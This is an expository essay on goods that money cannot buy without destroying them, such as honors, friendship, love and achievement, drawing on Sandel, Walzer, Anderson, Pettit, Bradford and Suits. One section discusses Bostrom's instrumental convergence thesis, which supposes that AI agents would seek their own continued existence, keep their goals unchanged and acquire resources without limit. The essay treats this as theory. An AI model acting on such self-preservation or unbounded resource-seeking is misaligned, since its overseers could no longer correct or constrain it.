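# Goods that money cannot buy without destroying them, and AI goals that resources cannot satisfy

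## What it means to say that something cannot be bought

Political philosophers use the phrase "the moral limits of markets" for a debate about which goods people should not buy and sell, and why. Since the 1980s they have argued over goods and services such as votes, kidneys, surrogate pregnancy, sex and military service. In most of these cases the buyer gets what he paid for, and the dispute is over whether anyone should have sold it to him. But with a few goods, such as an honor, a friendship or another person's love, someone who pays for the good seems to end up without it. These goods also raise a question about artificial intelligence (AI), because a well-known argument about AI treats money, computing power and other resources as useful for reaching almost any goal.

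In an essay for Boston Review, the American political philosopher Michael Sandel compares buying a kidney with hiring a friend. If the match is good, a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so paying for it does not spoil it, whatever may be wrong with the sale. A lonely person who hires a friend can get the mail picked up, the children looked after and some sympathetic advice, but not friendship, because "a hired friend is not the same as a real one."

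### Forbidden, wrong, or a failure

"Money can't buy it" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean that a law or shared rule forbids the purchase, that the purchase is wrong regardless of the law, or that someone who pays for the good will not get it.

The claims are independent. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys and many people think it wrong, yet a bought kidney still works. Hiring a companion is legal and need not wrong anybody, but on the usual view it does not produce a friend. Someone can also support a legal ban on a kind of sale without thinking the sale wrong in itself. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, imagines a social worker, Hanna, who sees nothing wrong in principle with paying for a baby in an adoption. She objects to a market in which supply and demand would set the value of a child, and she supports a full ban because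 she believes nothing less would stop such a market from forming.

A *good destroyed by purchase* is one that a buyer fails to get by paying for it, because the payment removes something that makes it that good. This is a harder obstacle than a law, which stops only buyers who obey it or fear the penalty, or a moral rule, which stops only those who care about it. An unscrupulous billionaire can probably get a kidney despite both, but the same money will not get him a friend. *Yes, Friendship and Love Can Be Bought and Sold* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, disputes that friendship belongs in this group, against what it describes as a philosophical consensus.

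### Walzer's blocked exchanges

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave one of the best-known lists of things that money should not buy in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). *Walzer and Justice* (Reiner, 2025) explains that, in his theory, who should have a good and on what grounds depends on the good's meaning in the society that creates it, rather than on a single principle for distributing everything. Affection, for example, is the right reason to start a romance but not to appoint someone to public office. Walzer tolerates inequality within any one sphere of life, but he fears a dominant good, above all money or political power, that its holders can turn into all the others.

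A *blocked exchange*, in Walzer's term, is a trade that a society's law, morality or shared understanding rules out. He thinks it a great mistake to try to abolish the market altogether, and writes that "the morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar." According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's chapter summary, his list of blocked exchanges includes human beings, votes and officials' decisions, criminal justice, freedom of speech and religion, marriage rights, exemption from military service and jury duty, political office, police protection and basic schooling, prizes and honors, love and friendship, and criminal sales such as murder and blackmail.

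The three claims sort these items very unevenly. The answers below are common ones, and not always Walzer's own.

| What someone tries to buy | Does the law forbid it? | Do people think it wrong? | Does the buyer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human being | Yes | Yes | Yes: control over the person and the person's labor |
| A vote | Yes | Yes | Yes: it counts like any other |
| Exemption from military service | Varies by country | Often | Yes: the buyer stays at home |
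| A murder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A court's verdict | Yes | Yes | In part: the defendant goes free |
| A prize or honor | Sometimes | Usually | No: the buyer gets a medal or a title |
| Friendship or love | Rarely | Opinions differ | No, on the usual view: the buyer gets company and services |

Most of the purchases on the list would succeed, and Walzer's objection depends on this. He worries that rich people will convert their money into power over others. If bought votes didn't count, there would be little need for a law against buying them. In a passage that the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) quotes, Walzer groups prostitution and bribery with simony, the sale of church offices, as trade in things that "ought never to be sold or purchased." He is calling such trade wrong rather than impossible, since someone who buys a church office does occupy it.

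Love and friendship therefore fit a little awkwardly in a list with votes and military exemptions. In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people can exchange them for money, and offers a different explanation of why some payments are wrong. The criticism has some merit, because neither votes nor friendships are on the market, but only votes need a society to keep them off it.

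A bribed verdict is a middle case, because whether money can buy it depends on what the buyer wants. A defendant who bribes the judge only to stay out of prison gets what he paid for. If he wanted the court to establish his innocence, the bribe fails, because the judge would have acquitted anyone for the same fee. Money may also buy a medal, but the medal is then a *substitute*, something that looks like the good and is for sale. Two people who disagree about whether money can buy an honor may just be thinking of different things, one of the medal and the other of what it is supposed to record.

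### Giving, selling, and trading in a market

It also matters which part of a transaction damages the good. Agmon, a political theorist at Oxford, starts with Waldron's remark about people's unease at a world where everything is for sale, has a price and passes through the marketplace. He objects that writers on the limits of markets treat these different conditions as one, and he distinguishes four terms. *Alienation* is transferring a good from one person to another, whether or not anyone pays. *Commodification* is buying and selling it, for money or by barter. *Marketization* is trading it within a market, meaning a large institution with competition, enforceable contracts and prices that follow supply and demand. *Privatization*, which matters less here, is transferring public goods and services to private owners.

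An objection to one of these need not be an objection to the rest. People who think a citizen may not pass on a vote object to any transfer, whether it is a gift or a sale. Few people, however, object to donating a kidney. Agmon describes a system in which the government buys kidneys at a fixed price and allocates them, also at a fixed price, to patients who need them. This system involves sales but no market. A critic who feared only that rich buyers would exploit poor sellers could accept it if it prevented the exploitation, but a critic who thinks nobody should put a price on a body part could not.

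Walzer's own example of military exemptions is hard to classify. He writes that selling them turns a public matter into a private transaction. Agmon offers two readings of this objection, and neither makes the payment itself the basic problem. On one, the duty to serve cannot be transferred, so a man who volunteers to take his brother's place without pay also violates it. On the other, Walzer objects to private individuals deciding who has to serve, which is an objection to privatization.

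Agmon examines which of these steps is objectionable. The same division can also be applied to purchases that fail. Giving doesn't destroy friendship, which consists mostly of affection that people freely give each other. A market isn't needed to spoil it either, since the whole difficulty already arises when one lonely man pays one neighbor, with no competitors and no going rate. So if anything here destroys the good, it is the exchange of affection for pay, which Agmon calls commodification.

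An honor works the same way when a jury awards it, since a jury that sells the prize hands over only the medal. But the winner cannot pass the honor on either. A champion can leave her medal to her daughter, but the daughter still has not won the race. For honors that rest on something the winner did, then, part of the obstacle to buying them is that they cannot be transferred, even as a gift.

Agmon's definition of commodification includes barter, so the payment need not be in cash. He sees no significant difference between paying for a kidney with money and paying for it with an apartment, and it is hard to see why someone hired with favors or introductions would be more of a friend than someone hired by the hour. Nearly anything of value might then count as a payment that destroys a good, but this category can become too broad. A review of Sandel's book for the Cato Institute argues that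 love and friendship are already a long-term barter, in which nobody would go on giving without getting back something at least as good. If that is right, the presence of exchange cannot distinguish a friend from a hired companion, and anyone who wants to distinguish them has to explain how returning a person's affection differs from paying for it.

People can also pay for a good to be provided without harming it. Agmon points out that judges draw a salary and that the parties often pay a fee to the court. Judging is a commodity in his strict sense, but most countries have no market for it, because the parties do not choose their judge and judges may not offer their services to whomever they like. A salaried judge still delivers a real verdict because nobody has paid for a particular outcome. Whether money destroys a good thus depends on what the money is for.

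### Goals and resources in AI

In the theory of AI, the buyer is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to reach goals. Its *final goals* are those it pursues for their own sake, and its *instrumental goals* are those it pursues only as means. Each goal has a *satisfaction condition*, which is what must be true for the goal to count as achieved. "Own a gold medal" and "win the race" have different satisfaction conditions, even if both lead to owning the same medal, because buying the medal would satisfy only the first.

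Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out two theses about such agents. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be superb at all of these and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but the thesis does not depend on it. It is enough that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs.

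Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible in principle, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intended. Within those limits, it allows for unusual agents, such as one with the final goal of earning an honor, which buying the honor would not satisfy.

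The companion thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because the same few things help with most projects. Bostrom discusses five: continued existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. *Resources* here means money, computing power, energy, materials and influence, taken as means to many ends. An observer who knew almost nothing about a powerful machine's final goals could still guess that it would pursue these five.

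In his formal statement of the thesis, Bostrom claims that achieving these instrumental goals raises an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations," and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the sentence leading up to that statement, he uses the stronger phrase "almost any final goal." Neither version covers all goals, and Bostrom himself gives exceptions for some of the other means on the list. More knowledge helps most agents, but an agent whose final goals include being ignorant of certain facts may prefer to know less. An all-powerful agent might decline to develop a technology if one of its final values forbids it. In both examples, the content of the goal makes a normally useful thing useless or harmful.

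He makes fewer concessions about resources, arguing that an extremely wide range of final goals would give a superintelligence without rivals a reason to acquire them without limit. He also observes that people accumulate much of their wealth for social aims, including status and friends. Status and friends are very close to the goods that money supposedly cannot buy.

Walzer, in *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)*, starts from the view that money is all-important, which he calls naive. He cites Ecclesiastes, "Money answereth all things," and Marx's picture of money as a pander who can couple any person with any good. Instrumental convergence is a more careful version of that view that covers every general-purpose means, not only money. Walzer answers the naive view with blocked exchanges, but most of those are rules, which an agent with enough power can break or have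 changed. A good destroyed by purchase would be a different kind of exception. Suppose that no amount of spending can satisfy an agent's final goal. Would money, computing power and influence still help that agent achieve its goal, as they help almost any other?

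## Why buying honors, love and friendship is said to destroy them

Sandel has argued many times that money "somehow" spoils the friendship a buyer wants. He uses that word in his Boston Review essay, a 2013 journal article, his Swiss lecture *What Money Cannot Buy*, and *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* (Sandel and Hoffmann, 2005), a lecture that his Harvard colleague Stanley Hoffmann introduced. Most people agree with him that the purchase fails. But whether it must fail, or fails only when the buyer gets caught, depends on what the money does to the good, which the word "somehow" does not specify.

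Honors, love and friendship all depend on another person's judgment or feelings. A jury has to judge that someone's work deserves the prize, and a friend has to care. Payment could interfere with this in at least three ways. It might turn an honor into a false report, give the other person the wrong reason for her esteem or affection, or make her care depend on payments that could stop. A bought good usually has all three problems, so it is hard to tell which one explains why buying destroys the good. Cases where nobody discovers the purchase help to separate them.

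### From the Nobel Prize to the wedding toast

Sandel's two clear cases are friendship and the Nobel Prize. Someone who cannot win a Nobel in the usual way will not get one by paying. In the lecture he published with Hoffmann, Sandel grants that a winner of baseball's Most Valuable Player award might sell the trophy, but says that nobody could buy the award. In Switzerland, Sandel contrasted such goods with a flat-screen television, which is just as good whether its owner bought it or received it as a present.

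Sandel places some goods between a friend, which money cannot buy, and a kidney, which it can. Money can buy these goods, but only in a reduced form. For a fee, the Tianjin Apology company in China would apologize to an estranged lover or business partner for a client who could not face doing it. Sandel asks whether a very expensive apology would mean more than a cheap one. It might mean a little more, because the price shows how much the client was willing to give up. But the client would still have avoided facing the person he hurt, which is mostly what an apology is for.

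A wedding toast is a similar case. ThePerfectToast.com sold custom-written toasts for $149, and a competitor sold ready-made ones for $19.95. Sandel imagines a groom who is moved to tears by his best man's toast and later learns that it was bought online. He thinks most grooms would then value the toast less. He writes in the Boston Review essay that the bought toast may have "worked," but perhaps only because it deceived the listeners a little.

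In *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (1998) generalizes from these cases to the *corruption objection*, the claim that buying and selling a good degrades it by valuing it in the wrong way. He also describes a coercion objection, that poor people who sell a kidney or a cornea may have no real choice. Making everyone roughly equal would remove the coercion but not the corruption. When Sandel asked his Swiss audience who favored a market in kidneys, only nine or ten people raised their hands. He then asked the audience to imagine a world without desperate poverty, and fewer than half still objected. He guessed that those who did thought selling organs degrading in itself. He does not conclude that the law should forbid everything that corrupts a good, since a ban may do more harm than the sale.

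Wells (2014), in *Review of Michael Sandel's What money can't buy*, complains that this argument rests mainly on readers' disgust. He asks why buying a toast is worse than politicians paying speechwriters, which hardly anyone minds. He suspects Sandel of treating whatever was for sale in Sandel's own youth as normal. Life insurance, which Sandel accepts, was morally controversial in the nineteenth century. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski likewise argue, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that the meaning people attach to market exchange is a social convention.

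Sandel can answer the critics at least in the case of the wedding toast. A politician's audience knows about speechwriters and wants to hear what he will commit himself to, which he does by giving the speech. Wedding guests take a toast as a sign of how well the best man knows the groom and how much trouble he took. If everybody hired a writer, guests would stop taking toasts as a sign of either. A bought toast would then deceive nobody, but it would also tell the groom very little about his friend. The critics are right that convention settles what people read into a toast, but that doesn't show that nothing is lost when the toast is bought.

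A more serious weakness is Sandel's step from these cases to kidneys. He hopes that the goods in the middle will show a connection between friends and kidneys. But unlike the groom who buys a toast, the patient who buys a kidney gets all of what he wanted. If the purchase degrades anything, it degrades the seller or our attitude to the human body. A reader can therefore accept everything Sandel says about prizes, friends and toasts and still favor a market in organs.

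### A prize that nobody knows was sold

Some of Sandel's own remarks suggest that a sold honor loses its value when people learn of the sale. "If word got out" that someone had bought the Nobel Prize, he says in the lecture in Sandel and Hoffmann, it would no longer convey the honor people associate with it. Universities also sometimes give honorary degrees to large donors. A degree whose citation thanked the recipient for ten million dollars toward a new library would probably not even count as honorary, so universities write citations that praise public service and philanthropic commitment. Admission to an elite university is also partly an honor, and he thinks universities can sell some places if they do so discreetly. The Wall Street Journal reported that Duke University, during a fundraising campaign, had set aside a hundred freshman places for children whose families could give large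 amounts. The report embarrassed Duke, but the campaign raised two billion dollars.

On this explanation, a prize is valuable because people take it as evidence that the winner did something excellent. Once they know that the jury sells it, they stop treating it as evidence, and the buyer gets only the object. This explains known sales well. It also implies that a sale nobody discovers leaves the buyer's reputation intact, so colleagues congratulate him, universities invite him to speak, and strangers trust his opinion on chemistry.

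Secret sales work only while they are rare. If a jury sold every prize, people would notice that the winners had done nothing remarkable, and the prizes would soon lose their value. The buyer must also be a plausible winner. But someone with enough money can often overcome these practical limits. If an agent's satisfaction condition is only that people believe it deserved the prize, money and influence remain very useful to it, though it has to pay for secrecy as well as the prize.

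Yet many people would say that the secret buyer has still not been honored, just as a forged banknote is still forged even if every shop accepts it. The public admires a chemist who made a great discovery, but no such chemist exists. If the buyer wanted good judges to think well of his work, he doesn't have that either, because the judges who took his money know he paid them.

A different sort of bribe shows that false belief cannot be the whole problem. Suppose that a chemist has done the best work of the year but is nervous and pays the jury anyway. If the jurors had read her papers and would have voted for her without the money, the honor seems more or less intact, even though the jurors are corrupt. If they took the money and never opened her file, she has an accurate certificate from people who had no grounds for issuing it. In both cases the public correctly believes that she deserves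 the prize, so the difference lies in why the jury chose her.

### Two medals and a price list for titles

People have openly sold Nobel medals without damaging the honor. James Watson, who shared the 1962 prize in physiology or medicine for the structure of DNA, auctioned his at Christie's in New York in December 2014 for about $4.76 million, including the buyer's fee. The buyer, the Russian billionaire Alisher Usmanov, then announced that he would return it because he thought a great scientist should not have to sell his medal. Buying the medal had not made Usmanov a laureate or taken that status from Watson.

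The Russian newspaper editor Dmitry Muratov, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, auctioned his medal in June 2022 to help children displaced by the war in Ukraine. An anonymous bidder paid $103.5 million, which went to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. That was far more than the medal was worth as gold or even as a souvenir, so the bidder was mostly making a donation. If anything, the sale raised Muratov's standing, because he had given up something precious for a good cause.

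An honor can survive a sale that everyone knows about, as it did in both these cases. The medals had already been won, and the auctions gave no reason to doubt how the Nobel committees had decided. To ruin the honor, someone would have to buy a committee's decision. In the terms of the previous section, each bidder knowingly bought a substitute.

Usmanov's purchase did earn him some honor, but it was for generosity. Esteem for generosity is the one kind that a person can earn by giving money away, which makes Sandel's honorary degrees harder to judge than his imaginary citation suggests. A donor who gives a library, asks for nothing and later receives a degree in recognition has not obviously bought it, since the university admires the gift, but a donor who makes the library conditional on the degree has. Both may give the same sum and hear the same speech at commencement, and if the first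 donor had hopes that he never mentioned, even he may find it hard to tell whether his gift was any different.

Buyers of British titles did pay for the decision to honor them. While David Lloyd George was prime minister, from 1916 to 1922, brokers sold honors for contributions to his political fund. The usually cited prices are about £10,000 for a knighthood, £30,000 or more for a baronetcy (a hereditary title), and at least £50,000 for a peerage. The best-known broker, Maundy Gregory, had an office near Downing Street. The trade became a public scandal in 1922, when the government proposed a peerage for Sir Joseph Robinson, a South African mining magnate whom the courts had recently ordered to pay about half a million pounds for cheating shareholders. Members of the House of Lords protested, and Robinson declined the title. In 1925 Parliament passed the Honours (Prevention of Abuses) Act,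 which made it a crime to give or accept money for procuring an honor. Gregory, convicted in 1933, is the only person to have been convicted under it.

These buyers got much more than Usmanov did. A man who bought a knighthood became a knight, and people addressed him as "Sir" and his wife as "Lady." A bought peerage came with a seat in the House of Lords and a vote on legislation. The payment did not legally void any of this, so a buyer who wanted only rank or a vote got what he paid for. But he did not get the country's recognition of his services, even if the title was officially listed as such. While the sale stayed secret, he could enjoy a reputation for having served, but nobody who knew how he got the title had judged that he deserved it.

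The sales also harmed honest recipients. Once the trade became notorious, the public could not tell which knights had bought their titles, so a newly knighted engineer or doctor came under the same suspicion as a profiteer. This helps to explain why Parliament passed a law against the trade instead of leaving buyers to waste their money. A secret buyer does get part of the good, and he gets it by using up trust that honest recipients and the Crown depend on.

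### Love in return for love

If the harm lies in a person's reasons for giving esteem or affection, hiding the payment does not help. A famous source of this idea is Karl Marx's *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*. Marx writes that an ugly man can buy the most beautiful of women, so money cancels the effect of his ugliness. A lame man can buy horses, and a scoundrel is respectable because people honor money "and hence its possessor." Marx complains that these purchases work, giving people the effects of qualities they do not have.

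Marx then asks the reader to imagine human relationships without this distortion, where "you can exchange love only for love, trust for trust." Someone who wants to influence others must stimulate and encourage them. Marx is describing relationships as they should be, so his claim doesn't imply that nobody can buy love today. But his description of the scoundrel contains an argument against bought esteem. If people honor a man only because he has money, they have no particular esteem for him and will honor the money's next owner just as much.

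Returning a person's affection differs from paying for it, although Marx's word "exchange" may seem to support the Cato Institute review's description of love as a barter. Marx calls unreturned love impotent and "a misfortune." A customer who pays and receives nothing has suffered more than a misfortune, because the seller owes him the goods or his money back, while nobody owes the unhappy lover anything. Friends do expect something back over the years, and one who never gets it may reasonably drift away, but it was not a debt he could demand.

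The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed this idea into a theory. *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990) examines what makes economic goods different from other goods. She answers in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as in different amounts. A University at Buffalo course guide lists her *modes of valuation*: use, respect, aesthetic admiration, friendly appreciation, romantic intimacy and loving commitment. Use, the lowest mode, is treating a thing as a means to one's own purpose and being willing to swap it for anything that serves that purpose equally well.

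Anderson thinks that use is the right attitude to ordinary commodities, and that the market has five norms that fit this attitude. In *Friendship and commercial societies*, Badhwar (2008) illustrates them with the purchase of a two-dollar hot dog. The sale is impersonal, since the buyer and vendor don't need to know anything about each other. It is egoistic, because each seeks his own benefit, and exclusive, because the hot dog belongs to one or the other. It is also "want-regarding," in that the vendor does not ask whether the customer ought to be eating hot dogs. Lastly, a dissatisfied customer goes elsewhere ("exit") instead of arguing for a better hot dog ("voice").

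According to Anderson, friendship has different norms. Friends do things for each other's sake and expect a return only in the long run. Trust and companionship are also shared goods, which neither friend can enjoy alone. *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout, summarizes her view as being that selling such a good treats something personal as impersonal and something shared as divisible. This partly explains Sandel's "somehow." The buyer wants someone to value him as irreplaceable, but the fee gives her a reason to value him as a customer, whom anyone with the same money could replace.

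Badhwar does not think markets and friendship are so far apart. Two strangers who play squash at a club use each other for a good game, and any player of the same standard would do, even if membership is free. In business, partners often come to like each other, and a regular customer may miss a shopkeeper who retires. Diamond merchants in New York close deals worth millions on a handshake. She argues that the hot dog sale is so impersonal because it is a brief exchange between strangers, and that the money has little to do with it.

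Badhwar's examples weaken Anderson's picture of the market, but they do less to weaken the claim that buying friendship destroys it. Badhwar accepts that the best friendships must be primarily ends in themselves and that a business relationship, as such, is primarily a means. It would be economically irrational for partners to keep trading after the trade had become useless to both, but it is normal for friends to keep seeing each other when neither has anything to gain. Nor did her shopkeeper and his customer buy each other's affection, which developed as they bought and sold groceries.

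A secret payment shows how this explanation differs from the one about false reports. Suppose a mother pays a student to befriend her shy son at college, and neither the son nor anybody else finds out. The son has company and good advice, and he believes he has a friend. If the harm came only from people finding out, nothing would be wrong while the secret held. But if friendship requires affection for the son himself, the student isn't his friend, because the student is there for the money. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will say the son is missing nothing. Most people would not want to change places with him, and they would pity him more for not knowing.

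A suitor can also keep the secret from the person whose love he wants. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with the handsome Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. A rich suitor could do the same by hiring writers and paying friends to praise him. Roxane's reasons are of the right kind, since she takes no fee and loves a man for his wit and feeling, but Christian does not have the wit. By the end he understands this and wants her to know the truth and choose between them. So the reasons for love must be true of the person as well as about him, and influence can fake such reasons where a plain offer of cash cannot.

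Money can still help someone who wants to be loved for the right reasons, because some lovable qualities take money to develop. Marx remarks in the same pages that a person with a vocation for study but no money for it has no "effective" vocation. If the suitor spent his fortune on a long education and became witty, Roxane could love him for wit he actually had.

### Care that would outlast the pay

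A friend's help is worth more than the same help from a stranger, and one explanation is that the friend would also have helped in other circumstances. The philosopher Philip Pettit develops this idea in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, friendship, love, honesty and respect are *rich* goods, and each consists in providing a simpler, *thin* good robustly, meaning in other circumstances as well as the actual ones. The thin good is favor for friendship, which roughly means doing things for another's benefit, and telling the truth for honesty.

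*Robustly* means across a range of possible situations, not only the actual one. A man who tells the truth because it suits him has provided the thin good, but he is honest only if he would also have told the truth when a lie was more convenient. Similarly, someone is my friend if she helps me now and would still help if I were less cheerful or if helping me became a nuisance. A hired companion provides the favor but does not provide it robustly, since she would stop if the pay stopped. The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Moral Reciprocity* quotes a plainer version: friends and family were there "when you needed them, not when you could pay for them."

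This explanation also counts a secret purchase as a failure. The shy son's companion would leave if the mother lost her job, and this is already true even if she keeps her job for life. The same applies to honors. A jury honors good work only if it would have refused the prize to bad work, whatever the author offered. So the nervous chemist who bribed her jury still has her honor if the jurors would have chosen her without the bribe and would have turned down a worse candidate who paid more. If they would have sold the prize to anybody, she does not have the honor, however good her work was.

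If the mother never stops paying, the son gets the same evenings and advice that a real friend would have given him, so it may be unclear why it matters so much what the companion would do if she stopped. Pettit gives a chapter of the book to the rationale for robust demands, and in *Restating the claims*, his reply to a group of critics, he notes that two of them, Benjamin Ferguson and Sven Nyholm, concentrate on that chapter. A comparison with bridges gives him some support. A bridge that would fall down under a loaded truck is a bad bridge, even if no truck ever comes, and the people who drive across it would want to know. What the companion would do if the money stopped is also good evidence of what he feels while he is being paid.

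But robustness alone doesn't make someone a friend, because money can buy some of it. The mother could put the money in a trust that pays the student for life, even if she goes bankrupt. She could add a bonus large enough to beat any rival offer, and a penalty if he ever leaves. The student would then continue his attentions through almost any change of fortune, but they would be no more friendly than before. Real friendship can also end. A woman who drops a friend after he betrays her was still a real friend to him before that.

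A defender of robustness therefore has to say which changes a friend's care should survive, and the natural answer depends on her reasons for caring. Her care should survive changes in what she gets out of the friendship, such as money or convenience, but it may end because of what the other person does to her or turns out to be. The trust fund fails to create a friendship because the student still stays for the money, which now arrives more reliably. An agent with very large resources could make hired attention as steady as it liked without coming any closer to having a friend.

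The two ideas also allow for a happier version of the story. Suppose the student comes to like the son over the winter, and by spring he would keep coming without pay. He has not told the mother, who keeps sending checks, and he keeps cashing them because he is short of money. He owes both of them an explanation, which may badly hurt the son. But on either account the son now has a friend, even though the mother is still paying the student. Her money did not buy the friendship, though the two would probably never have met without it.

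## Achievement, and goods lost by aiming at them

A woman who climbs a hard mountain alone and never tells anyone has still climbed it. Unlike an honor or a friendship, her achievement doesn't depend on another person's judgment or affection, so there is nobody for a payment to corrupt. But if she pays another climber to go up in her place, she hasn't achieved the climb, even if everyone involved is honest about it, because the payment replaces something she had to do herself.

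### A difficult process and its product

The philosopher Gwen Bradford developed a theory of this good in her book *Achievement* (2015). In *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford, 2016), a blog post that summarizes the book, she defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may be worthless. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. The process must be difficult for the person doing it, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

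Competence is necessary too. Someone who struggles toward a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of what he is doing, and happens to reach it, has not achieved it. Bradford allows for a good deal of luck, as in the development of penicillin, if the person was competent enough to deserve the credit. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) explains the book's more exact accounts of competence and difficulty. A person causes a product competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about, and building robots takes more of these beliefs than tying shoes. Difficulty is a matter of effort, and only effort above a certain intensity counts. Otherwise a very easy task that went on long enough could be more difficult than an hour of extreme exertion.

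Bradford defends the value of difficulty, even though people mostly try to avoid it, by arguing that it is good for us to exercise characteristic human capacities, which include the will as well as reason. She also points to hobbies such as baking bread and brewing beer, which people do even when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere.

This account applies even when no money is involved. A climber flown to the summit for free loses as much as one who pays for the flight. Money threatens achievements because it makes things so easy, and a powerful friend or a magic wish would threaten them in the same way. Friendship is different, because paying a companion gives them the wrong reason to care.

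### The cheat who does not win

People sometimes make things difficult on purpose. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, points out that a long-distance runner may want both to cross the finish line ahead of the others and to win, and that these are separate goals. A runner who cut across the infield could cross the line first but would not have won. Suits calls crossing the line first the *pre-lusory goal*, from the Latin *ludus*, game, because it can be described without mentioning any game. Winning is the *lusory goal*, which a runner can reach only by keeping to the rules. The rules forbid the most efficient means to the pre-lusory goal. For example, shooting a boxer is an effective way to keep him down for a count of ten, but it does not win the match. Players accept such rules only because they make the game possible. Suits therefore gives a short definition of playing a game as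 "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

He illustrates the point with two travelers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and he is annoyed to learn of a rule against going through B, which is the quickest way. He asks Jones, who is also heading for C, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. His goal is to get from A to C without going through B, and before Robinson does. Repealing the rule would get Smith to his concert sooner but leave Jones without his race. Jones's satisfaction condition covers the route as well as the destination, so a free ride through B would not meet it.

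In *The Nature of the Virtues*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) describes a similar loss, but locates it in the player. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have candy. He gives the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another fifty cents' worth for each win. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat, provided that nobody notices. But in time the child may come to care about the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for. A child who cheats then defeats "himself or herself" rather than MacIntyre.

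MacIntyre calls candy, money and prestige *external goods*, because there are always other ways to get them. The skills and pleasures particular to chess are *internal goods*. A person can get them only by playing chess or a similar game, and only people with experience of such games can judge them. He finds internal goods in any *practice*, his term for a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Architecture, farming and physics are practices, but bricklaying and planting turnips are not.

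Suits and MacIntyre give different reasons why the cheat fails. In a passage from *The Grasshopper* (1978) quoted in The Marginalian (2026), Suits says that a player who cheats to get the pot has changed his goal from winning a game to gaining money. This is true even of a single hand of poker, however good the player is. MacIntyre's child misses out on something that takes years to acquire. A grandmaster who cheats once has not won that game but keeps nearly all the skill that chess taught him, whereas a beginner who cheats every week also fails to learn anything.

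Neither of them objects to players who earn money. In *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by Hurka and Tasioulas, the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a golfer who plays only for the income. He has to play golf to get paid, so he obeys all the rules and is really playing golf. The child in MacIntyre's example also learns chess only because someone offered candy. MacIntyre adds that practices need institutions such as chess clubs and laboratories, which have to raise money, although their need for money always threatens to corrupt the practice. A person who is paid to do something difficult still does it, but paying somebody else to do the difficult part endangers the achievement.

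### How much of a climb can money buy?

Most real purchases leave the buyer doing part of the work. Mountaineering is a useful test case because climbers can buy almost any amount of help.

A man who stays at home and pays someone else to climb Everest has achieved nothing on the mountain, because the achievement requires him to do the hard part himself. People can do some other things through a hired agent, including taking revenge. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, observes that an angry man who wants revenge is not satisfied if his enemy has an accident, or if a third person hurts the enemy first, because the suffering must come about through the avenger. But a man who hires a killer is responsible for the death, and a court will convict him of murder. He has usually had his revenge too, since revenge requires only that he be responsible for the harm.

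Flying to the summit puts the buyer there in person, but, as Bradford says, it is "hardly an achievement." That is true of a passenger. A pilot can achieve something remarkable by flying there, as the French test pilot Didier Delsalle did when he landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in 2005, though this was not the achievement of climbing it. The landing was difficult because the air at that height is barely thick enough to hold a helicopter up.

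Some climbers fly only part of the way. In April 2014 an ice avalanche in the Khumbu Icefall, on the usual route from Nepal, killed sixteen Nepali guides and mountain workers, and most of the roughly 300 climbers with permits went home. The Chinese businesswoman Wang Jing flew over the icefall by helicopter and reached the summit on May 23 with five Sherpas. A writer for National Geographic (2014) compared Everest with the America's Cup, in which only the wind may drive the boats, and said that the climb begins at Base Camp. By that standard Wang did not climb Everest, although she did climb the upper part, which is difficult in itself.

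Clients of commercial expeditions walk the whole way, but with a lot of help. A passage on the blog Farnam Street describes plastic surgeons and chief executives who pay Sherpas to carry their loads, bridge the crevasses with ladders and lay six thousand feet of fixed rope, with "one Sherpa pulling and one pushing." These clients are probably working harder than they ever have, so they pass Bradford's test of difficulty. They do less well on competence, because a client who could not choose a route, read the weather or turn back at the right moment without being told knows rather little about how she got to the top.

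Hurka's theory gives a way to estimate the loss. He thinks achievements are more valuable when they involve many smaller goals, each a means to a larger one. In his simplified scoring, every goal a person achieves other than by luck earns one point, plus one for each goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose that reaching a summit requires two intermediate goals, each of which requires two smaller ones. The four smallest goals earn one point each, the two intermediate ones three each, and the summit seven, for a total of seventeen. Hurka does not discuss guides, but suppose the climber hires one to take over an intermediate goal and the two below it. If hiring him counts as one small goal, her total falls to eleven, a loss of about a third.

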